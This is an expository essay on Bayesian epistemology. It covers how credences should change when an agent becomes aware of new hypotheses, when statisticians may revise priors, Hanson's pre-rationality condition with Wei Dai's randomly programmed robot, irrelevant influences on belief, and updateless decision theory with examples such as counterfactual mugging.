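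Pettigrew's own example targets this version. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give a credence of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, a German school that wants the state to set firm rules for markets. You might now reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4. Your credence that Jan is a liberal rises to 1/2 while the other two fall, so the old ratios change. Someone could object that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories. Pettigrew answers that in politics the level at which a position is classified does not indicate how many people hold it.

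### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Pettigrew then asks what each of the main arguments for conditionalization would require of an agent whose awareness has grown. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but their requirements differ when awareness grows.

Greaves and Wallace's argument from expected accuracy compares plans for updating. An agent can't consciously plan for a theory it has never thought of, so Pettigrew suggests treating the plan as a disposition instead. But the agent must still calculate how accurate the plan would be in each possible world. For evidence, it can do this because each world settles what the agent would learn there. If a scientist distinguishes worlds only by whether theory T or theory U is true, however, those worlds don't settle which new theories she will hear of. She therefore can't calculate the plan's accuracy, and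 the argument permits any response to a new theory.

We could do the calculation for her by extending her prior to cover the ways her awareness might grow. On this calculation, she should keep every old credence exactly as it was, a norm Pettigrew calls Conservatism. The scientist would then keep her credences of 0.4 and 0.6 and have a credence of 0 in V. Pettigrew objects that it begs the question to evaluate her response only from viewpoints that already agree with her old prior. Gallow's argument, in which the agent stops caring about accuracy in worlds its evidence has excluded, also leads to Conservatism when the agent divides an old possibility more finely. Since Jan's case involves no new evidence, your credence that she is a liberal would have to stay at 1/3.

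The Dutch book and accuracy-dominance arguments support only a much weaker requirement, that the agent's prior be a weighted average of the credences it might end up with. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You would lower your credence that she is on the left to 5/12 if you came to distinguish socialists from communists, and raise it to 7/12 if you came to distinguish two kinds of conservative. There seems to be no reason for either change, but the two new credences average to 1/2, so the requirement allows them. The requirement is weaker still if we use it to judge only the agent's actual response, because we can nearly always invent a response to some discovery the agent didn't make that would have balanced the actual one.

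Pettigrew concludes that becoming aware of new possibilities constrains an agent's credences much less than getting evidence does. Philosophers such as Hedden, who think each body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, avoid the problem because they consider the scientist's old credences irrelevant. For everyone else, the arguments that tie an agent to its prior when it gets evidence leave it considerable freedom when it has a new idea.

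### As if the theory had been there from the start

The scientist could use that freedom by following de Finetti and Savage's advice, which Lin cites, and setting her credences as if she had included the new theory from the start.

Suppose the scientist began with a credence of 0.5 in each of T and U, then made an observation with a probability of 0.2 if T is true and 0.3 if U is true. Updating on it gave her credences of 0.4 in T and 0.6 in U. She decides that she would have given V a credence of 0.1 at the start, leaving 0.45 for each of the others. Her new credences depend on how probable the observation is if V is true.

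| Probability of the observation if V is true | T | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 0.353 | 0.529 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 | 0.398 | 0.597 | 0.004 |

The ratio of T to U is still 2:3 in every row, so here the retroactive rule agrees with reverse Bayesianism and also sets V's credence. But the agreement depends on her taking V's starting credence equally from T and U. If V is closely related to T, she might have split T's 0.5 evenly between T and V and left U with 0.5. After an observation that had probability 0.9 given V, she would then have 0.118 in T, 0.353 in U and 0.529 in V, and the ratio of T to U would have dropped to 1:3. The reasoning about Jan is similar. Pettigrew defends the four equal credences as the ones you would have started with if you had known about all four positions.

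An advantage of the retroactive rule is that it lets old evidence support a new theory. Einstein, for example, took general relativity's explanation of an already known peculiarity in Mercury's orbit as powerful support for the theory. Ordinary conditionalization can't represent this. Once an agent is certain of evidence E, its credence in any hypothesis given E equals its current credence in that hypothesis, so conditionalizing on E can't raise that credence.

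The rule lets the scientist regret her standards in a fairly full sense, because she can compare her actual credences with those a better prior would have produced from the same evidence, and judge her own to be worse. But she has to invent the better prior after seeing the evidence, when she already knows which value would favour V. Nobody can check that she would really have given V a prior of 0.1 rather than 0.001.

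### Leaving room for unknown theories

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed these ideas into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their agent has a list of explicit hypotheses and a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the truth is not yet on the list. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the agent moves it out of the catch-all and onto the list. The idea of a catch-all goes back to Shimony and others.

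An agent can't say how probable the catch-all hypothesis makes any evidence, so Wenmackers and Romeijn offer several ways to handle it. In the "vocal" version, the agent uses symbols for the catch-all's prior and for the probabilities the catch-all gives the evidence, and carries them through every calculation. In the "silent" version, all credences are conditional on the truth being on the current list. The agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior, and credences in the old hypotheses shrink in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism. In a retroactive variant, the agent chooses a prior for the new hypothesis and calculates its posterior from the old evidence. In the "hybrid" version, the agent follows the silent version until a new hypothesis arrives, then takes that hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all's.

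de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, reports work with Tom Sterkenburg on whether open-minded Bayesians have the convergence guarantee of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem from the moment someone adds the truth to the list. They do if the number of new hypotheses is finite, since after the last one they are ordinary Bayesians. If false hypotheses can keep arriving for ever, none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees it.

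A simple example shows why the silent version fails. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent's list of hypotheses includes this one. Every so often, someone suggests that the next toss is certain to be heads, and the agent gives the suggestion a credence of 0.6. Half of these suggestions are immediately proved false, but others follow. The agent's credence in heads therefore keeps returning to at least 0.6 and never settles at 0.5.

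Requiring the agent to take old evidence into account makes the problem worse, because people usually design new hypotheses to fit the evidence they already have. When a fair coin is tossed twenty times, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the resulting sequence a probability of only about one in a million. A hypothesis devised afterwards can imply that this sequence was certain. Even if the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of only one in a million, its posterior is about one half.

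The hybrid version does not prevent this, even though the catch-all has limited credence, because new hypotheses can have tiny priors. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis and the catch-all both start at 0.5. After ten tosses, someone proposes that the results so far were inevitable and that the coin will land heads from now on, and the agent gives this a prior of 1/2¹⁰. After twenty tosses, someone makes a similar proposal, which gets a prior of 1/2²⁰, and so on. Together these priors take less than 0.001 from the catch-all's credence. Yet each new hypothesis has twice the posterior of the fair-coin hypothesis when it is proposed, so the agent's credence in heads returns to at least 5/6 every ten tosses.

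Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" agent, for which old evidence counts neither for nor against a new hypothesis. The agent still takes the new hypothesis's prior from a limited catch-all, but it stipulates that the hypothesis gave the old evidence the same probability as the agent did. In the example, the proposal made after ten tosses would get a posterior of about 0.002 instead of two thirds, and later proposals would get smaller and smaller posteriors. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a version of the convergence guarantee then holds.

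The drawback is that a physicist who followed this rule would give general relativity no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. The rule stops an agent from being misled by hypotheses made to fit the data, but it also stops the agent from rewarding a theory that fits old data for a good reason. Which effect matters more seems to depend on where the hypotheses come from. Sterkenburg and de Heide deliberately consider the worst case, in which the agent has to accept every suggestion it receives. They acknowledge that scientists usually look for new hypotheses only when the present ones fit badly.

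### Whether results can show that a prior was wrong

In all of these cases the agent thinks of something new. Statisticians argue about a related situation, in which surprising data make someone want to replace a prior. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo collects several of their answers in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*

Senn's view is the strictest. His criterion for whether an approach is Bayesian is that no possible results should make its user wish to change the prior rather than update it. If some results would, the prior is wrong even if those results never occur. Suppose a doctor would abandon her prior after five positive tests in a row, because the credence it prescribed would seem absurd to her. By Senn's criterion, her prior is wrong before anyone has run a test. He thinks de Finetti's theory is this demanding and does not allow a statistician to go "back to the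 drawing board". On this view a Bayesian can have hindsight regret, but regret of standards would show that the person had never had a proper Bayesian prior.

I. J. Good's device of imaginary results is an attempt to pass the test. Before collecting any data, the statistician imagines all the possible results, works out the posterior a prior would give for each, and chooses a prior that would be acceptable whatever happened. This resembles Lin's method of judging priors by their posteriors, and it lets the statistician discover any regret about their standards while they can still act on it. For a few blood tests, the doctor could check every row of the table. But even twenty coin tosses have over a million possible sequences, and the physicist whose photon measurements matched the digits of pi would have had to imagine that coincidence in advance. Good conceded that a statistician could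 change a prior after seeing the results, and justified this by what he called type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking.

Dennis Lindley was more willing to change a prior. He wrote in 1971 that if a prior led to an unacceptable posterior, he modified it to fit properties that seemed desirable in the inference. That looks like regret about his original standards, but five years later he said that he didn't know what a "right" prior would be, because "the Bayesian theory is about coherence, not about right or wrong." The two remarks are compatible if the unacceptable posterior shows that his own opinions conflict, and he changes the prior to remove the conflict without claiming that the new one is closer to the truth. Henry Kyburg drew a harsher conclusion from the same subjective starting point. He argued that if people can be mistaken about a prior only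 by making a logical error, then a prior is an assumption with consequences that neither criticism nor further evidence can correct.

Mayo worries that Lindley's policy invites people to adjust their priors until they get the results they want. David Cox sees nothing intrinsically inconsistent in changing a prior after seeing data, but warns that it can make even very surprising effects seem plausible in retrospect. If the doctor revises her prior to get from 0.45 to 0.90 only because 0.90 seems about right, she has in effect chosen her posterior directly, and the calculation adds nothing. According to James Berger, experts have typically seen the data by the time anyone asks for their priors, so there is often no prior formed without seeing them.

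### Checking and replacing the model

Andrew Gelman, commenting on Mayo's post, describes a procedure that treats revision as routine. The statistician sets up a provisional model, calculates the posterior, and checks whether the conclusions make sense. If they don't, the statistician has information that the model leaves out, and so improves the model and starts again.

Suppose a statistician thinks that an average lies between 0 and 100, spreads the prior evenly over that range, and then finds measurements clustered around 140. Conditionalization can't raise the credence that the average is above 100, because the prior sets it at zero. Another commenter on the post says it would be reasonable to widen the prior and run the analysis again.

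Gelman objects to asking whether one may change one's prior, because the question singles out the prior. A Bayesian model also includes assumptions about how the data arise, for example that errors are independent or that two effects add together. These assumptions are just as open to doubt, and often matter more. When a model fails, either part may be at fault, and Mayo asks how anyone can tell which.

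His procedure makes regret possible in a way that the no-regret argument doesn't consider. Gelman's statistician has written down a prior that captures only some of what she knows. When she finds a conclusion absurd, she is comparing the model with opinions she never wrote down. She has regret of standards about the model, but not necessarily about the deeper judgement she used to find its fault.

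The economist Pietro Ortoleva has proposed a similar formal rule, which Schipper takes as his starting point. An agent has credences about which of several priors is best and uses the most probable one. If an event occurs that this prior gave a probability below a fixed threshold, the agent drops the prior, updates its credences about the priors, and switches to whichever is now most probable. This agent violates conditionalization, but its list of priors, its credences about them and its threshold still determine in advance what it will believe after any evidence. Gelman's statistician is less constrained, because she may not have a replacement in mind until the model fails.

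### The cost of a test the model passed

Senn's main objection concerns cases where the model passes the check. Two statisticians might use the same model, obtain the same data and calculate the same posterior, but one would have kept the model whatever the data had been, while the other would have replaced it if the results had looked wrong. Senn argues that the first is entitled to a stronger conclusion. The second doubted the model but calculated the posterior without allowing for that doubt, so the posterior is too confident.

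Suppose a statistician analysing a drug trial has a credence of 0.8 that her model is adequate. She runs a check that an adequate model would pass 90% of the time and an inadequate one 40% of the time. It passes, which raises her credence in the model to 0.9. According to the model, the probability that the drug works is 0.95. If the model is inadequate, she thinks the data leave the question even. Her overall credence that the drug works should then be

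0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

If she reports the model's 0.95, she gives the drug about a 5% chance of being useless when her own opinions imply nearly 10%.

Senn compares a prior to data already in hand. A prior for a coin's bias may have the same effect as having seen nine heads and one tail, and no statistical method would allow someone to change those nine heads because of how the coin landed later. He says that someone who wants to change the prior must have been relying on a more complicated model that they never stated. He grants that informal judgement is sometimes needed to rescue the formal method, but finds this not entirely satisfactory. He adds that non-Bayesian statisticians can cheat in the same way, although they increasingly accept that they should report how they searched for a model and widen their margins of error to account for the search.

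A Bayesian could do something similar by stating the complicated model. In the drug trial, the statistician would report 0.905, which requires her to say how probable it is that her model is inadequate and what the data would show if it were. She can do this for failures she has thought of, such as patients who didn't take their pills. For a failure nobody has imagined, she can't calculate what the data would mean, which is the same difficulty Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent has with its catch-all.

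## Learning where one's prior came from

An agent can come to doubt its prior just by learning where that prior came from, whereas a statistician usually replaces a model because its conclusions look wrong. People learn that they owe some of their opinions to their genes or upbringing, and an artificial agent might learn that its programmer picked its prior at random. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Robin Hanson (2006) argues that an agent's beliefs about where its prior came from limit which priors it can rationally have.

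### Pre-priors

In the models economists normally use, each agent has a prior over a set of possible states of the world, and each agent's prior is the same in every state. So every agent is certain of everyone's prior, and none can assign a probability to having received a different one. Such a model can't represent someone who thinks she was equally likely to inherit her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism.

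Hanson solves this problem by putting the ordinary model inside a larger one:

1. He pairs each ordinary state with each way of distributing priors among the agents. In one pair, for example, it rains tomorrow, Ann has prior P and Bob has prior P′.
2. He gives each agent a probability function over these pairs, which he calls a pre-prior. It represents what the agent would have believed at an imaginary earlier time, before anyone had a prior. Different agents may have different pre-priors.
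3. He requires each agent's prior to match its pre-prior, once the pre-prior takes account of who received which prior.

The last step is the pre-rationality condition. Let qᵢ be agent i's pre-prior, and let p₁ to pₙ be the priors that the n agents receive. For every ordinary event E and every way of distributing the priors,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

The agent's prior must look as if the agent had reached it by conditionalizing its pre-prior on the news of who received which prior.

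The right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior. Once we fix that prior, changing the others doesn't change the probability of E, so the agent must treat them as giving no further information about E. Its own prior, however, must be informative about E. Suppose the agent could have received P, which gives E a probability of 0.7, or P′, which gives it 0.4. The pre-prior must then give E a probability of 0.7 if the agent receives P and 0.4 if it receives P′. So the agent must believe that it would have been less confident of E only in circumstances where E really was less likely.

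Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only as far as it varies with his own. Neither can think that their priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises what each must believe as "my prior had special origins". He finds this hard to reconcile with what we know about genes and culture, and concludes that people can rationally have different priors only if they disagree about how those priors arose.

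### A prior chosen by a coin toss

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski discusses an example from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide which of two priors to give a robot. If it lands heads, the robot gets an optimistic prior, with a credence of 2/3 that another coin will land heads. If it lands tails, the robot gets a pessimistic prior, with a credence of 1/3.

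The two priors are equally likely, so the pre-rationality condition determines every number in the robot's pre-prior for the programmer's toss and one later toss.

| | Later toss lands heads | Later toss lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot gets the optimistic prior | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Robot gets the pessimistic prior | 1/6 | 1/3 |

According to the table, the two coins will land the same way with probability 2/3. But the programmer used an ordinary coin, which has no connection with the later toss. If the tosses are independent under the pre-prior, the probability of heads on the later toss must be the same whichever prior the robot gets. The condition would then require 2/3 to equal 1/3, so the robot can't satisfy it.

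The same two priors would be acceptable if the programmer had chosen between them using a device that predicted the later toss correctly two times out of three, picking the optimistic prior whenever the device predicted heads. The table would then be accurate. If the toss were independent, the programmer could satisfy the condition only by giving the robot the same credence either way.

Hanson argues that siblings are in a similar position to the robot. If there is a gene for optimism, a woman is no more likely to inherit it in circumstances where optimism is appropriate, and her gene is no better a guide to the truth than her sister's. If she accepts this, she violates the condition by letting her prior depend on which gene she inherited. Letting it depend on the average attitude of the species may be permissible, but that wouldn't justify differences between people's priors.

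People learn about genetics during their lives, so an imaginary earlier self would not have known about it. Hanson replies that his results still hold if we add any background information B to both sides:

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, B) = pᵢ(E | B).

B can therefore include whatever a person knows about how people come to have their priors.

### A coherent robot with no reason to change

Wei Dai doubts that the condition applies to the robot. Suppose the robot has the optimistic prior and considers all coin tosses independent. When the programmer explains how he chose its prior, it conditionalizes on the explanation and its credence stays at 2/3. It can agree that its credence would have been 1/3 if the programmer's coin had landed tails, but think that credence would have been wrong. By the Brier score, it expects a credence of 1/3 to do worse than its own by 1/9, so it has no regret of standards.

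Trying to satisfy the condition doesn't help the robot find a better prior. If it constructs a pre-prior from its present opinions, the pre-prior will give heads a probability of 2/3 whichever prior the robot gets. That probability matches the robot's actual prior and conflicts only with the pessimistic one it could have had. The robot can therefore conclude that only the pessimistic prior is faulty, and a robot with that prior could reason the same way about the optimistic one.

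Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though it breaks no law of probability. But he accepts Wei Dai's complaint that Hanson's paper gives such an agent no guidance on how to become pre-rational.

Wei Dai also objected that the condition assumes a rational creator. Hanson replied that the point is to take account of the information in how one was created, which has little to do with whether the creator was rational. Demski thinks the assumption is easy to see in the mathematics, but suggests a more charitable reading in which a person first uses the background information B to correct for the known accidents of her origin, then treats any remaining influences on her credences as rational.

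Hanson responded to the objection about the lack of guidance by saying that a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point is too hard to find, so researchers should collect constraints on rationality gradually. Demski points out that Wei Dai asked about a much more specific case, a robot that already meets every standard Bayesian requirement. Demski compares Hanson's proposal to John Nash's definition of equilibrium in game theory, because it would have been unreasonable to expect Nash to also explain how players could reach an equilibrium. He likewise doesn't expect Hanson to explain from the start how to become pre-rational, but he thinks that if nobody could ever explain it, this would count against the condition.

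### Cosmic rays and average priors

Demski describes a robot that could correct itself when cosmic rays alter its memory and, in effect, give it a new prior. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can make the robot look for signs of damage. Suppose a ray changes its credence that a bridge is safe from 0.3 to 0.9. If the robot finds evidence that a ray hit that memory cell, it can disregard the 0.9 and work out a new credence from its other beliefs. This only works if the damage is limited. If the ray also made the robot certain that its memory was sound, the robot might be coherent and have no reason to repair anything.

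Demski is less sure about pre-priors themselves. A real agent doesn't have one, so it is unclear why the agent should care about a constraint that refers to one. We could instead interpret the pre-prior as the agent's actual beliefs about what the world would have been like if the agent had received another prior. He finds this less objectionable but doubts it is the right approach, because it raises difficult questions about counterfactuals.

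An agent that wants to correct for chance could move to the average of the priors it might have received. Demski thinks something like this seems reasonable for beliefs, though not for values. A commenter on his post objects by imagining that everyone rolls a die at birth for each proposition and starts with a credence of one tenth of the number rolled. The average credence is 0.35, but the commenter sees no point in exchanging one arbitrary number for another. Another commenter correctly replies that averaging reduces the expected squared error. If everyone moves to 0.35, the average Brier score over the six possible rolls falls by about 0.029, whether the proposition is true or false.

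But that calculation is from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know what she will roll. A woman who rolled a six has a credence of 0.6, and she expects 0.35 to do worse than her own credence by 0.0625. She will accept the argument for averaging only if she is willing to evaluate priors as if she had not yet received one. Hanson's pre-priors represent that viewpoint formally, but that doesn't show she has to adopt it.

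Demski attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, the view that discovering a bias in the process that produced an agent's prior is not enough to oblige her to give it up. On this view, no argument can convince every possible mind, and all justification eventually relies on something the agent takes for granted, so nobody can justify a prior completely through an endless chain of unbiased steps.

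Levi's position is similar in that he criticises "pedigree epistemology", the idea that epistemology should focus on justifying people's current beliefs. In an article on Charles Peirce, Sterkenburg and a co-author argue that Peirce resisted this idea too. If agents need to justify only changes to their standards, a prior with a poor pedigree isn't automatically defective. But learning about its origin could give an agent reason to doubt it, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that such a reason is never good enough.

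### Irrelevant influences on belief

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about ordinary beliefs. In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on the world. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Studying at Oxford seemed to explain why Cohen accepted the distinction, even though it has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

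Roger White argues that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because of other things they reveal, especially disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that the same worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into holding the same belief, nobody would dispute it, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing should still doubt it.

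In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) thinks that whether the scholar should become less confident depends on how the influence worked. In Elga's version, the scholar tosses a coin to choose his university. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students violate them by trusting the local experts too much, the scholar should become less confident because he has probably failed to meet his own standards. Elga compares him to a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel, then realises that a lack of oxygen at her altitude may have impaired her reasoning without her noticing.

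If the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the scholar has no special reason for doubt and can consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. Wei Dai's robot could reason the same way about its programmer's coin flip.

Elga defends this with the case of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide which of two treatments to give her. One makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and the other makes them seem less so. Jill could clearly learn this without becoming unreasonable, for example by watching a video of the toss. That would be impossible if it were never reasonable to stand by a judgement while believing that a coin toss determined how one would make it. The argument shows that she can reasonably have some opinion about God while knowing that it depends partly on the coin, but not that she can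 remain as confident as before.

Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that a person's standards may themselves require her to become less confident when she learns that an irrelevant factor influenced them. He thinks ours often do. We prefer theories that explain striking facts, and people's reliability about so many subjects is a striking fact. Discovering that we could be reliable about something only by accident therefore gives us some reason to doubt that we are reliable about it.

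Schechter compares two beliefs about where our standards came from. On the first, God gave us correct standards because he wanted us to have them. On the second, God chose our standards by tossing coins. In either case, we have no independent evidence that our standards are correct, but only the first belief explains why they would be. Schechter admits that this explanation might not convince a sceptic. Schwarz makes a related point about the idea that rational priors should reliably lead to the truth. We have to use our own priors to decide which priors do so, and the ones that pass are those that agree with ours.

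Miriam Schoenfield argues that more than one response to the same evidence can be rational. If she is right, people needn't always worry that a different upbringing would have led them to a different response. But as Vavova notes, Schoenfield thinks Cohen may still have reason to worry, because his discovery could be evidence that he reasoned in ways that conflict with his own standards.

Vavova proposes that people should set aside a belief and their arguments for it, then revise it if their other beliefs give them good reason to think they are mistaken about it. In her main example, data you see in an experiment convince you that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then tell you that they used subliminal images to make half the participants interpret the data in a particular way, and that they can't tell which half you were in. You can't dismiss this by saying that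 pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half they didn't influence.

Vavova rejects the stronger principle that people should revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are not mistaken, because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once. She imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to evaluate his situation with, so her own principle doesn't require him to revise his belief in it.

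Her principle therefore applies to parts of a prior, but not to a whole prior at once. Wei Dai's robot can set aside its opinions about how often coins land heads and still understand that its programmer chose between two incompatible credences at random. At least one of those credences must differ from the true chance, so the robot has good reason to think its own might. If it set aside its entire prior, it could no longer judge whether the programmer was telling the truth.

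### When news about origins is ordinary evidence

Sometimes conditionalization already determines how an agent should respond to news about the origin of a belief. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield gives an example of someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that a wall is red. The wall looks red to her, so her credence rises. Then she learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, and her credence returns to 0.5. Both changes follow from her prior, because she treated the wall's appearance as a reading from an instrument that might be faulty.

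The pilot's case is harder because, before take-off, she already has a high credence that her fuel will last given certain gauge readings, and she considers the later state of her brain irrelevant to this. If she conditionalizes, she will ignore the warning about oxygen. She might try to treat her own reasoning as an instrument for measuring what the gauge readings support. But the warning would bring her back to 0.5 only if she had started with a credence of 0.5 that the readings support having enough fuel. Schoenfield argues that the readings alone would then give her no reason to expect enough fuel, and if she understood this, she couldn't judge that they did. Schoenfield suggests instead that the pilot, in her immediate opinions, defers to the opinions she would reach on reflection as she would to an expert's. The warning about oxygen gives her a reason to stop deferring to them.

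An agent can treat news about where her prior came from as ordinary evidence if that prior already includes the appropriate conditional credences. For example, the doctor, who took her original credence of 0.01 from medical statistics, might learn that the figure was a misprint for 0.10. She can conditionalize on this without criticising her standards, because she always treated the figure as a report that could be wrong.

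An inherited bias can work the same way if experience can reveal it. One commenter on Demski's post would treat news of a genetic tendency to optimism like a test result showing that their estimates were too high. If they had already corrected their estimates after such a test, the news would make no difference. But some biases can't be tested this way. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a hypothetical AI whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still distorts its opinions about everything it doesn't know.

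If the news is irrelevant under an agent's prior, it can't by itself justify regret of standards. The agent must also accept a norm that its prior violates. Wei Dai's robot might come to accept that its confidence about one coin shouldn't depend on how its programmer's coin landed. It would then have the same kind of reason to criticise its prior as someone who notices she has a credence of 0.7 in heads for a coin she knows is fair. Without such a norm, the robot can coherently keep its credence at 2/3 even after learning everything about its origin.

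The case for accepting the norm is strong here because the robot understands how the programmer chose its prior and can see that the choice had nothing to do with other coins. The case is weaker if an agent needs the disputed part of its prior to work out how it was created or what the alternatives were.

Even if the robot accepts the norm, it has learned only that its credence of 2/3 was arbitrary, which doesn't establish that 1/2 is correct. It could follow Levi's advice and adopt the whole range from 1/3 to 2/3. If it can then toss the coins a few hundred times, the range should narrow, unless the range includes priors that hardly respond to evidence. Jill might adopt a similar range of credences about God, but she has no comparable experiment to narrow it.

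## Agents that act on their initial prior throughout

The agents discussed so far act on their current credences, so evidence can change what they do even if their standards never change. Wei Dai, who described the robot with the randomly chosen prior, has also proposed a theory on which an agent always uses its initial prior to choose its actions, whatever it learns. Such an agent never has reason to regret a decision, judged by that prior. But a mistake in the prior can go on affecting its actions long after the evidence has revealed the mistake.

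### Choosing a policy once

Wei Dai presented the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it is now known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. It evaluates policies, where a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In the formal version by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every policy f before it receives any input:

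EU(f) = P(h1 | f) × U(h1) + P(h2 | f) × U(h2) + ...

Here h1, h2 and so on are the ways the world might go, P(h1 | f) is the initial probability of h1 if the agent follows policy f, and U(h1) measures how good the agent considers h1. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. After that, it only has to look up what the policy prescribes for what it observes.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can make its actions depend on what it observes. In one of Wei Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it receives a strictly proper score. The best policy under its initial prior is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that conditionalization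 gives.

An agent that acts on its initial prior throughout does what an updating agent would do whenever its results after each observation depend only on what it does after that observation. As in Greaves and Wallace's proof, it can then choose the best response to each observation separately, and an updating agent would choose the same response. The two agents can act differently if what an agent would do after one observation affects its results after another.

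### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov gives the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You first hear of this when Omega appears, tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money. You will never meet Omega again.

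| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected result by the initial prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent is now certain that the coin landed tails, so it considers only the third column and refuses to pay. An updateless agent is equally certain of tails and would bet on it, but it pays because it chooses its policy by the last column.

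The agent also has no regret when judged by its initial prior, because it followed the policy that ranks highest under that prior. It will use the same prior for any later evaluation, so nothing it observes can change the ranking. As with accuracy, this is not evidence that the prior is good.

An updating agent that hears about the offer before the toss prefers paying but can foresee that it will refuse, so it has reason to bind itself. Nesov suggests that it could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. After tails, paying would then cost $100 and refusing $1,000, so it would pay. The contract is worth $4,950 by the agent's prior. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, both have this problem, and that agents with such conflicts have an incentive to modify themselves.

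Philosophers sometimes call an agent "inconsistent" only if it makes a plan and then fails to carry it out. An agent that foresees its refusal and plans accordingly is consistent in this sense, but it would still buy the contract.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game with the same structure that doesn't require anyone to announce a prediction. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. She then loses, in dollars, the square of his credence that the card is high. If the card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, his credence stays at 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time. Before she looks at her card, she would therefore like to commit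 to never showing it. An updateless player can keep a low card hidden without having made that commitment.

Philosophers disagree about whether the updating agent has made a mistake. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that a decision theory is not at fault if it leads to bad results only for agents that can't bind themselves. In their example, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but she will lose 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and lose nothing.

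Meacham (2010) rejects their principle in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He develops an alternative, cohesive decision theory, on which an agent performs whichever act belongs to the plan that is best according to its initial credences. Such an agent would therefore pay Omega without a contract.

### Possibilities that never go away

An updateless agent has to consider beings it will never meet. One of Nesov's readers imagines a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent's initial probability of meeting No-mega is p, and otherwise it will meet Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. It still uses its initial p in this calculation after it meets Omega.

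Demski makes the losses clearer by having Omega return every week forever, always using the result of the same toss. The coin landed tails, so the agent pays $100 each week, but it would have received $10,000 each week if the coin had landed heads. By the initial prior, every payment is as good a deal as the first, so the agent never stops. After fifty years it has paid $260,000 because of a possibility it ruled out at the start. Demski expects people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and perhaps more so if Omega uses a digit of pi, which could never have been different. Some readers saw nothing new in this, since a single mugging could also involve regular payments. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

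Demski finds another example, "Lizard World", more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of 0.01 to a world where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updating agent on Earth. If the reward is $1,000,000, then under the prior, refusing to pay Omega has an expected value of $10,000, while paying has an expected value of only about $4,900 (0.99 × $4,950). The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World. If the lizards instead rewarded agents for ignoring smoke alarms on Earth, the agent might ignore them, however much it had learned about fires. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior will probably contain many possibilities like this.

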